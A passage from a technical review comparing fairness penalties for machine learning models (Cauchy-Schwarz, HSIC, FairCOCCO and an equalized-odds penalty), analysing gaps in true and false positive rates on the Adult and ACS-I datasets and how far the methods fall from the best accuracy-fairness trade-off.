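The adversarial results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points for the gap in true positive rates. The versions of maximal correlation and mutual information tested here don't condition on Y, so their results provide little evidence about the Equalized Odds methods of Mary et al. and Steinberg et al.

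The Cauchy-Schwarz result on Adult looks close to Equalized Odds, but the false positive rates must differ. About 31% of men and 11% of women in the data have high incomes. If men and women have the same true positive rate and the same share of positive predictions, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{women}}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{men}}=\frac{0.31-0.11}{1-0.11}\,\big(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{men}}\big).$$

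If the model identifies 60% of high earners, its accuracy of 83.3% and the remaining 2.4-point gap in positive predictions imply a false positive rate of about 15% for women and 5% for men. The reported gap doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only people with high incomes.

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's advantage over HSIC on Adult also depends on the cut-off. Among high earners, the average scores of men and women differed by 15 points with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and 16 points with HSIC, even though the gaps at the cut-off were 2.3 and 18.5 points.

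A penalty that conditions on Y did much better on Equalized Odds. The paper's test on ACS-I included a simple penalty that matches men's and women's average scores at each outcome.

| Penalty | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in average score, Y = 1 | Gap in average score, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Equalized Odds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

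With the simple penalty, the gaps in average scores were about a tenth as large as with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. For two groups and a binary outcome, conditioning on Y therefore seems to matter more than the choice of distance. The Cauchy-Schwarz experiments cover only binary variables, so they don't test the continuous case, where kernel measures are most useful.

### How close the methods come to the best trade-off

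A method can outperform other methods and still be far from the best possible model. In 2024, Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the best attainable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and found that most of the fair representation learning methods and more than 1,000 pretrained models they evaluated fell far short of them.

The kernel experiments don't include such an estimate, but their results give a rough limit. A fair model cannot be more accurate than the best model without a fairness constraint, so if the network without a penalty is close to that best model, a better fair method could recover at most about as much accuracy as the penalty lost.

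On Adult, FairCOCCO loses about 1 percentage point of accuracy at a true positive gap of 4 points. On Communities and Crime, squared error rose by 0.41, so there may be much more room for improvement. Some of that loss may be unavoidable because the inputs lack information that a fair model would need. Finding out how much would require estimating the best trade-off between error and unfairness for that dataset, or finding a method with lower error at the same level of unfairness.

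Published numbers are not enough to determine which method comes closest to equalized odds. On Adult with sex as the attribute, the plain network's true positive gap is 19 points in the experiments of Liu and colleagues but 8.4 points in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a difference larger than most of those between penalties. None of these papers compares FairCOCCO, HSCIC and CIRCE with one another on fairness data. Testing all three with the same network, data split and tuning effort would allow a direct comparison of true and false positive rates.
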